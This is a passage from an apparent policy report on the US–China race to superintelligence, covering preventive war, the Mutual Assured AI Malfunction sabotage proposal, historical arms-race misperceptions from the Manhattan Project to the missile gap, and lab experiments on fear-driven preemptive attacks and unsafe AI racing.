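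Rendall and colleagues, citing the RAND working paper, give reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Training an AI also looks harmless, which makes it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over it. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

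Chinese leaders might not see it that way even then. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for IAPS, Oscar Delaney expects China to watch American projects closely and thinks American security is too weak to prevent this. He also notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. This scepticism lowers the risk of an attack for now. If it disappeared suddenly, perhaps because of one alarming American result, Chinese leaders would have very little time to find a response other than attack.

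### The espionage dilemma

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for any country that tries to win the race to superintelligence. If foreign spies can steal its research and models, rivals can keep pace and the country gains little by racing. If the spies can't, rivals will fall behind and have a reason to attack.

There is precedent for stealing a rival's secrets, since Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project. A government could try to protect its secrets better by cutting its computers off from outside networks and watching its staff, but this costs money and may drive talented researchers away. It probably also means putting the whole project in a few guarded places, which an enemy could destroy more easily in a single missile attack.

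Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a significant risk of war:

- The rival might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then it isn't racing, and the main reason to race against it disappears.
- The leader might hide its progress, but it would have to conceal its electricity use, its supply of chips and the movements of its researchers.
- The rival might think it could still win, but this requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

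The dilemma is less strict if theft partly succeeds. A rival with fewer chips can't make full use of a stolen model, so theft might cut the leader's seven-month lead to three months. The rival would then have less reason to attack, and the leader would still have some time for testing. But any increase in the lead still gives the leader more time for testing while giving the rival more reason to attack. The lead of one or two years that Aschenbrenner wants for safety is also the kind most likely to convince China that it is about to lose for good.

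### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think states could use the threat of sabotage to create stability. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes a bid for superintelligence expects its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds. The United States and China would each face this threat from the other.

The threats form an escalation ladder. A worried state begins with covert sabotage, then moves on to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough before it tries dangerous ones.

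In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney break the reasoning into three claims and a conclusion, with the United States in the lead. The claims are that superintelligence would give its owner world domination, that China would rather risk war than accept American domination, and that the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China. The conclusion is that both countries settle for slower development and peace. It doesn't follow if any of the three claims is false.

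The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the theory that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim would destroy the attacker in return. Under MAD, each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it needs weapons that will survive a first strike and a way to know who fired. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM requires neither, because the threat is to stop a project before it is finished. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

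Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects too well. This would help with the problem of promises, because a leader that keeps its data centres within reach of its rival's weapons gives the rival a way to punish a broken promise, at least until superintelligence arrives. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that rivals who can damage each other's projects will agree to inspections, and eventually to limits that the rivals can enforce.

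It is less clear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper blurs the two, and they assess MAIM as a forecast. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents expect it to become the default, but they also urge the United States to warn that any rival's bid for superintelligence will provoke retaliation, and to expand its capacity for cyberattacks. A Chinese reader could easily take this advice as preparation for an American lead rather than for a balance of power.

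### Red lines and visibility

A threat can't deter a rival who doesn't know what would trigger it. AI improves in small steps, so it is harder to tell when a rival has crossed a red line than when it has launched a missile. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis applies a checklist of seven conditions for deterrence to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and considers the unclear red line MAIM's biggest weakness. He worries about "salami slicing", in which a state moves towards a forbidden goal in many steps, none of which seems to justify a war.

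Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without humans. He expects such a fleet to take months to produce a superintelligence, and thinks rivals could notice and disrupt it in that time. Abecassis replies that the fleet might work too fast for that, and that the line is at about the last moment when a rival could act anyway. A general model that is good at programming is probably also good at AI research, so a developer may approach the line without aiming for it. Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make a model more capable after training it.

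Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the interval at months to years. The AI Futures Project's August update gives them some support, since it made very fast intelligence explosions less likely in its model. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival seems eager to test the limit. However, everyone notices a power cut, while an outsider would find it hard to say when AI-assisted research had become fully automated research. METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, and no event marked that change.

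A foreign government also has to monitor its rival's AI development from a distance. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers might spread training over many sites or hide data centres underground. Even a government that could see every building might misjudge what the models inside could do. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because without inspections a state can't see whether its rival has crossed the line, and so can't credibly threaten to respond. To get the inspections, it would have to threaten something else, such as AI projects that pose no danger, and the rival would probably treat that as blackmail.

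In a commentary on the proposal, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a related worry that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are right that a frightened state might attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. But a state whose intelligence is too poor to time an attack also can't time its deterrence, so the reply doesn't show that MAIM would work.

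### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Sabotaging a training run may achieve little. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice a problem and could go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is one of the most admired cyberattacks in history, but Abecassis writes that it probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have hit. Computers for AI are spread among companies that use different hardware, and their owners could switch them off when an attack began.

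Physical destruction is more thorough but harder to carry out. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the three RAND critics, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise how exposed the targets are, because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Protecting them would take a good deal of time and effort that the developer could otherwise spend on AI. Both may be right about different projects, since disabling one enormous training site would be much easier than stopping all advanced AI work in a continent-sized country.

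If sabotage only delays a project, the leader may bid for superintelligence anyway. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 0.8, a successful bid at 1 and a sabotaged bid at 0.75, because the sabotaged bid wastes some money. The bid is then worth making if sabotage works less than 80% of the time. If a failed bid wastes nothing, and so is also worth 0.8, the threat of sabotage doesn't deter the leader at all. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, make this objection when they argue that the loss from halting one's own programme is "essentially the same" as the loss from an attack on it.

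The attacker could deter the bid by threatening more than sabotage. If a failed bid also brought attacks on the rest of the country, so that it was worth only 0.3 to the rival, sabotage would have to work only about 29% of the time. Abecassis calls this a move from deterrence by denial, in which the rival expects to fail, to deterrence by punishment, in which it expects to suffer. He thinks MAIM would not be a strong enough deterrent without punishment, and that punishment is much more likely than denial to escalate.

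Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods, such as fully automated research, might also push it towards safer ones. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

But a delay can also reduce safety. If sabotage takes away six months of the leader's seven-month lead, the leader has only one month left for testing. In the example of a risk that falls from 20% to 2% over two years, this raises the leader's chance of disaster from about 10% to about 18%. Sabotage that slows both sides equally avoids this problem, because the leader keeps its lead and safety researchers have more time. Abecassis reports that this commonly happens in tabletop exercises, where each side slows the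 other and neither stops.

Theft might be a better form of sabotage than destruction. A commenter defending MAIM in a reply to Wildeford and Delaney argues that stealing a model counts as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap in capability. Theft destroys nothing and is easier for the victim to ignore. But it leaves a second state with a dangerous system, which eases the fear of domination while making loss of control more likely.

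### Escalation between nuclear powers

A state might be too afraid of retaliation to threaten even an effective attack. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering sabotage of an American project might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same policy as evidence that vague threats work. If it deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter some of the attacks on which MAIM depends.

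The United States could strengthen this effect deliberately. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the country protects its AI projects, hides their progress and commits to massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They call this risky but "not obviously riskier" in substance than MAIM without clear red lines, and it would keep open the possibility of an American victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if states protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, a rival that wanted to stop them would have only missiles left, so its first step would be one of the most dangerous.

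Researchers also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state bidding for total dominance is the coercive one and that its rivals would be defending themselves. Most governments now regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once officials understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But both rival governments would have to change their view, and the one in the lead has an obvious reason to keep treating an attack on its data centres as an act of war.

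States that can't compete may be the most dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia, which has nuclear weapons but a weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leaders or stealing their models. An agreement between the United States and China would not remove this risk unless it also reassured Russia. Making defeat less terrible would reduce the risk from all such states. In the table above, lowering enmity from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the acceptable risk of war from 83% to 38% when sabotage works half the time. The defences that Frelinger and Mueller recommend against rivals' AI-enabled weapons could therefore make a country less likely to attack as well as to race.

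### Earlier red lines and Taiwan

Abecassis wants to keep deterrence but have the threat of attack apply much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments can see factories and data centres more easily than they can judge what a model can do, and a state that attacked at that stage would not be acting in the last weeks before a superintelligence. The drawback is that everyone would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI. This would amount to a moratorium backed by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, called for something similar in TIME in 2023, writing that the members of an international agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. So people who reject MAIM in favour of a moratorium may still need a credible threat of attack, though the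 threat would enforce a rule that most states had accepted.

Drawing the line at chip manufacture would focus attention on Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China claims the island, and the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight to defend it. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to escalate into war. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. China could slow American AI by interrupting Taiwan's production, without striking the American mainland.

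Cutting off the supply of chips from Taiwan would take effect slowly, because chips already in American data centres would keep working. A blockade in the middle of an intelligence explosion would probably come too late, so a government planning one would need to act while superintelligence still looked some years away. A war over Taiwan would also be hard to limit. The United States would be defending its supply of chips as well as Taiwan, and if its leaders believed that superintelligence would decide the future balance of power, they would have more reason to fight for the island than they have now.

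## What earlier arms races show about fear of a rival

Americans have twice hurried to build a new weapon because they believed a dictatorship was about to have it first. They feared a German atomic bomb in the Second World War and a Soviet lead in long-range missiles in the late 1950s. We later learned that the Germans and the Soviets were doing much less than the Americans thought. In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield (2022) concludes that clever and well-meaning people can wrongly convince themselves that they are racing, and he worries that people working on AGI will do the same.

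### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He had read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic war, so he assigned his patent application to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret. In January 1939 he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium. Szilard recalls in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he immediately wanted to hide further results from the Germans. His colleague Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10% and preferred to play down the possibility, but Szilard thought it was more cautious to assume it would work.

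There was little direct evidence of a German atomic bomb project. The letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein (1939) signed in August cited only two signs of one. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute repeating some of the American work on uranium.

These fears alone did not start a race. At a meeting that October, an army officer told Szilard and his friends that wars are won by the morale of the troops, not by weapons. The government provided $6,000. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. Roosevelt approved a serious programme only in October 1941, after much prodding from the British.

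Fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942. Many people believed Germany might be up to two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had seen no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew whatever the Americans knew. His warning also helped him get more support for his own work.

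He was right about what the Germans knew, but they thought a bomb would be harder to build. That same month, German physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected one to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country was short of materials and workers. Germany decided against a crash programme and kept a modest research project on reactors. Its scientists didn't expect anyone else to build a bomb in time either. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how the captured German physicists, who had thought they were far ahead of the Allies, reacted with disbelief to the news from Hiroshima.

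In 1942, American and German scientists both thought Germany was ahead in nuclear research. The Americans hurried because they were afraid Germany would build an atomic bomb first, while the Germans saw no need to hurry.

### Why the Manhattan Project continued

British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German atomic bomb programme was making no real progress. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) dates this discovery to as early as that summer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat the conclusion as final while any real possibility of a German bomb remained.

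A hypothetical example shows why he might have thought so. Suppose Groves had put the chance of a German crash programme at 50%, and British spies had an 80% chance of detecting one if it existed. When they found nothing, his estimate should have fallen to about 17%. Few generals would have stopped work with a one-in-six chance that Germany was building an atomic bomb.

In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably racing the enemy to build an atomic bomb. By June he was speaking of the race in the past tense. In November the scientists of the Alsos mission, who followed the Allied armies into Europe to inspect laboratories and seize papers, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the following spring, when the Allies had captured the German scientists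 and their materials.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project to deter Hitler, left Los Alamos after hearing this news and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He is the only scientist known to have resigned for this reason. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that he had already begun to doubt his fear because the work was taking the Americans so long. He had also heard Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies.

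When Rotblat asked his colleagues why they stayed, they most often said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought these were the scientists with a social conscience, and that the majority were happy to let other people decide how to use their work. The CERN Courier finds it remarkable how few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, although Germany was nearly beaten and everyone knew Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

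Secrecy made it harder for Rotblat's departure to influence anyone. Intelligence officers had compiled a dossier that accused him of spying. He showed that parts of it were invented, and the chief of intelligence conceded that it was worthless. The chief still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist who later became a whistleblower, wrote that the authorities threatened Rotblat with deportation. Rotblat's account doesn't mention this threat.

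By 1945 the United States had other purposes for the bomb, and it used the weapon against Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. Einstein later regretted his letter. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, he said he would not have lifted a finger had he known "that the Germans would not succeed."

### How the Soviet Union responded

While the Americans were racing Germany, they gave the Soviet Union a reason to race them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission, which Szilard had wanted in order to keep Germany from learning anything. Flyorov guessed that the work had become secret because somebody was building a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

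The Soviet project stayed small during the war, although spies at Los Alamos kept it well informed. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Some Americans had estimated that it would take a decade. Belfield thinks the American sprint brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps ten years, because no country would easily have spent 0.4% of its national income on them in peacetime, and the Soviets could not have caught up so quickly without stealing American secrets. He suggests that the world might have had a better chance of controlling the bomb if it had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

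This is speculative. British scientists had also worked out that a bomb was feasible, and a Soviet government aware of this might have built one first. But the American project clearly helped the Soviet Union, its next rival, as well as the United States.

### The bomber and missile gaps

In the 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was overtaking them. From 1954 to 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, hundreds of long-range bombers. The United States enlarged its own bomber fleet. American U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, found far fewer bombers than expected. According to Belfield, the Soviets had only 30 M-4 bombers that year and built only 93 in total, and these lacked the range to attack the United States.

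Americans then began to fear Soviet missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American tests failed in June and December of that year. In November the Gaither Report, by a panel that advised President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". By the summer of 1958, the Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviets would almost certainly have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and expected them to have thousands later in the decade. A force of that size might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the country unable to retaliate. In this report's terms, the Air Force and the CIA feared that the Soviet Union was about to gain a decisive advantage.

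Satellites began to return photographs in August 1960. By 1961, according to Ellsberg, American intelligence had found four Soviet missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The intelligence agencies' declassified estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet total at 10 to 25 launchers. Both figures are lower than the American total and a small fraction of what the Air Force had predicted.

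Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, realised that the new figure should also change his view of Soviet intentions. The years from 1959 to 1962 were the Soviet Union's only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States. It could have built many more missiles in that time but hadn't tried. This made it hard to believe that the Soviet leaders were planning to conquer the world as Hitler had.

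Several groups had benefited from the overestimate. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, gave high figures. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so a low estimate suited them, but their lower figures were right. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election, and it is still unclear whether he believed in it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The bluff made his country look stronger than it was, but it also gave the Americans a reason to build more missiles.

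In October 1961 a senior American official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Belfield, following Ellsberg, suggests that this humiliated Khrushchev and that the Soviets responded with the largest nuclear test in history, but Khrushchev had announced the test a few days before the speech. Still, having his bluff publicly exposed may well have helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

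The American build-up continued after the gap had disappeared, and it helped to start the missile race that the Americans had wrongly believed they were already in. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more.

### Whether they were wrong to be afraid

Belfield proposes that experts make sure a rival is really sprinting before they support a sprint of their own. He also warns them to be suspicious of secrecy and not to give up their influence too easily, since neither American programme could have succeeded without scientists. RAND's analysts in the 1950s worked seventy-hour weeks and thought they alone understood the danger. Access to secret estimates made Ellsberg and his colleagues there more confident, but the estimates were wrong. Ellsberg didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live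 to collect it, and Belfield has heard people in AI say the same.

But a mistaken fear of a rival can still be reasonable. German scientists had discovered fission, Germany was conquering Europe, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been appalling. Belfield concedes that the physicists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. A shorter version of his argument, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), goes further and calls them "surely right" in 1942. Sputnik and the failed American tests also made the fear of a missile gap understandable, at least in 1957.

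The two cases also can't show how common such mistakes are. A commenter on Belfield's essay pointed out that he had mentioned errors in the other direction but hadn't let them affect his conclusions. Belfield agreed that his cases didn't establish a pattern and said he had meant them as a cautionary tale. The table includes two cases in which Americans underestimated their rival.

| Programme | What many American officials believed | What the rival was doing |
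|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1942 | Perhaps two years ahead | Modest research on reactors |
| Soviet bombers, mid-1950s | Hundreds | 30 M-4s in 1956 |
| Soviet long-range missiles | Several hundred by 1960–61 | Four found by 1961, or 10–25 launchers |
| Soviet atomic bomb, late 1940s | Up to a decade away | First test in 1949 |
| Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | Nothing on a large scale | A vast secret programme |

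The evidence better supports the narrower lesson that arms programmes tend to outlive the fears that started them. The physicists had good reason to start but a much weaker one to continue after November 1944, and only Rotblat left. The Kennedy administration knew by the end of 1961 that there was no missile gap but kept building missiles. By then each programme had money, staff and new justifications. Someone might support a sprint towards superintelligence on the condition that it stops if the rival turns out not to be racing, but that condition would probably be hard to enforce.

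### A rival that did race in secret

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned them internationally. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many of them at institutes that were officially developing vaccines and other medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the programme's true scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

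People who want to race against China can reasonably cite this case, because the United States stopped and the Soviet Union promised to stop but didn't. However, Belfield counts it as another mistaken race, because the Soviets apparently assumed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and were also cheating. Both descriptions may be true. He adds that the Soviet programme's large bureaucracy had an interest in expanding it, which would have encouraged officials to believe the worst about the Americans.

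If he is right, Nixon's restraint was real but failed to reassure the Soviet Union, and the convention had no inspectors who might have done so. In a trust dilemma, a state that stops racing reassures its rival only if the rival can see that it has stopped.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed and later treaties worked

Governments tried to prevent the nuclear arms race at the start. In March 1946 a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. Any national plant of that kind would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to work out whether it was peaceful. If a country seized the authority's plants on its territory, other countries would notice and have time to respond.

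President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations that June, and Baruch made it harsher. He wanted punishment for violators to be guaranteed, with no veto for the great powers. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first, then discuss how to enforce the ban. Neither side would go first, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

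Historians disagree about who was more to blame for the plan's failure. Belfield cites work that stresses the American government's lack of interest and other work that stresses Stalin's distrust. Stalin's scientists were already working on a bomb, and the plan would have stopped them while the Americans kept their weapons and the knowledge of how to make them. The United States would have had to give up its monopoly and trust inspectors in a closed country.

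The Baruch Plan is also the nearest precedent for Aschenbrenner's idea that the United States should use a clear lead in AI to negotiate. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union still preferred catching up to accepting the plan. But it could expect to catch up within a few years. A country that saw no hope of doing so might accept a similar offer, or it might attack.

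The agreements that did limit nuclear weapons came later and were less ambitious. In 1963 the Americans, British and Soviets banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections those would need. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and limited missile defences. Each could count the other's silos by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites. By 1987 the Soviet Union was willing to admit inspectors, and under that year's treaty on intermediate-range missiles the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

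The Soviet Union broke two arms control treaties from 1972, but American satellites could detect only one of the violations. In 1983 they spotted a radar station at Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defence, and the Soviets eventually admitted the violation and took the station down. The other treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, was harder to check. Satellites couldn't tell an anthrax laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, and the Soviet biological weapons programme went on for nearly two decades.

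Other things besides visibility had changed since 1946. By 1972 both superpowers had enough weapons to retaliate after a first strike, so a few hidden missiles would not have won a war. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and they could draw on existing ideas about arms control. Belfield notes that several founding books on the subject appeared in 1961, and that some of their authors' colleagues later worked on the 1972 agreement. The superpowers already had thousands of nuclear weapons when they made that agreement, but a treaty on superintelligence would have to work before anyone had built it, which makes it more like the Baruch Plan than like the later treaties.

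### How far the comparison with superintelligence goes

Nuclear weapons and superintelligence both raise the fear that a hostile power will gain a decisive advantage in secret, but superintelligence would also endanger its maker. Once physicists had settled the worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, building one carried little risk of destroying the country that built it. A small chance of a German bomb was therefore enough to justify an American one. If Groves's 17% were instead the chance that a rival would build superintelligence safely, a government with an enmity of 0.9 should build its own only if the risk of disaster were below about 15%.

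This makes a mistaken race to superintelligence more harmful than a mistaken race to the bomb. It should also make cheating on an agreement less attractive, because a state that secretly built extra missiles at least expected them to make it safer. But this only works if the cheat believes in the danger. The Soviet officials who ran the biological programme presumably knew their germs could infect Soviet citizens, but they carried on even after Sverdlovsk.

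Superintelligence would also be much harder to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Chips and data centres are easier to count, but counting them doesn't show what the models running on them can do. The *Bulletin* article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could easily fake advances in AI and lead others to waste money trying to match them. Khrushchev's bluff lasted until satellites photographed his missile sites, but photographs would not expose a similar bluff about AI.

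Companies sell access to their models, so foreign governments can try them and judge some capabilities more easily. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy so far than in the nuclear arms race. But companies still hold back their newest systems, which would matter most in an intelligence explosion.

Companies also have a commercial reason to race that doesn't depend on foreign rivals. In October 1939, Szilard asked Union Carbon and Carbide to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite for an experiment. When a director asked what the practical applications would be, Szilard couldn't say, and the company offered only to sell him the graphite. Without the war, there might have been no crash nuclear programme for many years. AI, by contrast, already has paying customers, so companies would keep competing even if every government became certain that its rival had stopped racing. Better intelligence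 about rivals could still persuade a government not to start its own Manhattan Project, or to stop citing a foreign threat as a reason to leave its companies unregulated.

The nuclear precedent also helps show how much a lead is worth. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe or building its own bomb. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders didn't want another war. A government with superintelligence might have more power and fewer scruples, and what happened under Truman is weak evidence of what Hitler would have done with the same monopoly.

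## What wargames and experiments show

The people who built the first atomic bomb feared Germany, but they were also curious, ambitious and at war, so it's hard to tell how much difference the fear made. In a laboratory, researchers can design a game in which fear is almost the only reason to attack, run it with hundreds of people and change one rule at a time. Wargames are much less controlled, but their players face choices more like a government's.

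### Attacking out of fear

In one example of a trust dilemma, two strangers sit at computers in separate rooms with $15 each. Either can press a button that costs a dollar, destroys $10 of the other's money and disables the other's button. If neither presses, both keep their $15. Pressing never earns anyone money, but a player who thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the other is about to press should press first to protect their own money.

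These figures are invented, but Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) tested people on a game of this kind in *Preemptive strike*. They found that a significant proportion attacked merely because the other player might, although neither side had anything to gain from attacking. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on these experiments, Simunovic adds that people paid to protect their money when they would have earned more by staying passive, even when it was unreasonable to expect an attack.

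Some of the attackers might have been spiteful rather than afraid. A researcher can test for this by giving only one player a button. That player has nothing to fear, so anyone who still pays to hurt the other must have another motive. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a follow-up with 176 participants, confirmed that people attacked out of fear rather than spite.

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, came closer to reproducing the fear of a decisive advantage. In their first-strike game, two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns far less from then on and can't strike back. The longer the peace lasts, the more each player has to lose from an attack. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite, the fear of spite,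 and trust. They found that players strongly feared spite even though there was no pure spite among them, much as the American physicists feared a German project that hardly existed.

Abbink and de Haan report that players were considerably less hostile when they trusted each other. This is what one would expect in a trust dilemma, and it would be harder to explain if the players had simply wanted to dominate each other.

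These games show that people who have no quarrel with each other will give up something to escape a threat, but not that they would accept a 10% risk of extinction to do it. Attackers in the games gave up a small, known amount to make themselves safe, while racing to superintelligence or attacking a nuclear power could destroy the country it was meant to protect.

The players also had no history with each other. In the 2013 and 2017 experiments, the researchers sorted people into "minimal groups", which have no real meaning for their members, and people attacked members of their own group about as often as members of the other. American and Chinese officials know a good deal about each other, including some things that alarm them. They also decide in groups. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier studies which found that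 belonging to a group makes people greedier. Both differences might make governments more aggressive than strangers at computers, though governments also have diplomats, experts and more time to think.

### Bargaining with a rising power

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a laboratory test of the theory of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks because its rival can't commit to being generous later. In the experiment, one player is a rising power and the other a declining one. The rising player offers a division of the prize, and the declining player accepts it or fights. The odds of winning a fight then shift towards the rising player, and they bargain again.

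Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller, and also when the rising player could commit to its later behavior. Both results fit the theory, and they suggest that a seven-month lead in AI is less likely to provoke a preventive attack than one that looks permanent.

Communication also reduced the number of wars, which is more surprising because talking doesn't bind anybody. Repeated play helped too, presumably because a player who broke a promise would face the same person again. High costs of fighting almost eliminated preventive war after some first offers.

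Those results are mildly encouraging, because superpowers can talk and a war between them would be extremely destructive. The effect of repetition is less encouraging, because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage doesn't expect to play another round on anything like equal terms.

### People playing an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, is the most direct test of whether people cut corners on safety in a race. It uses the game described earlier, in which a company moves one step per round if it develops AI safely and one and a half if it doesn't. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338.

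The race has a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Players receive small payments in each round, and the winner also gets a prize of 100 units, worth £2. Players who tie split the prize. A setback wipes out all of a winner's earnings from the race. The chance of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner acted unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

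The table shows a player's expected earnings in a race of exactly nine rounds, calculated from these rules, and what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who never is | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

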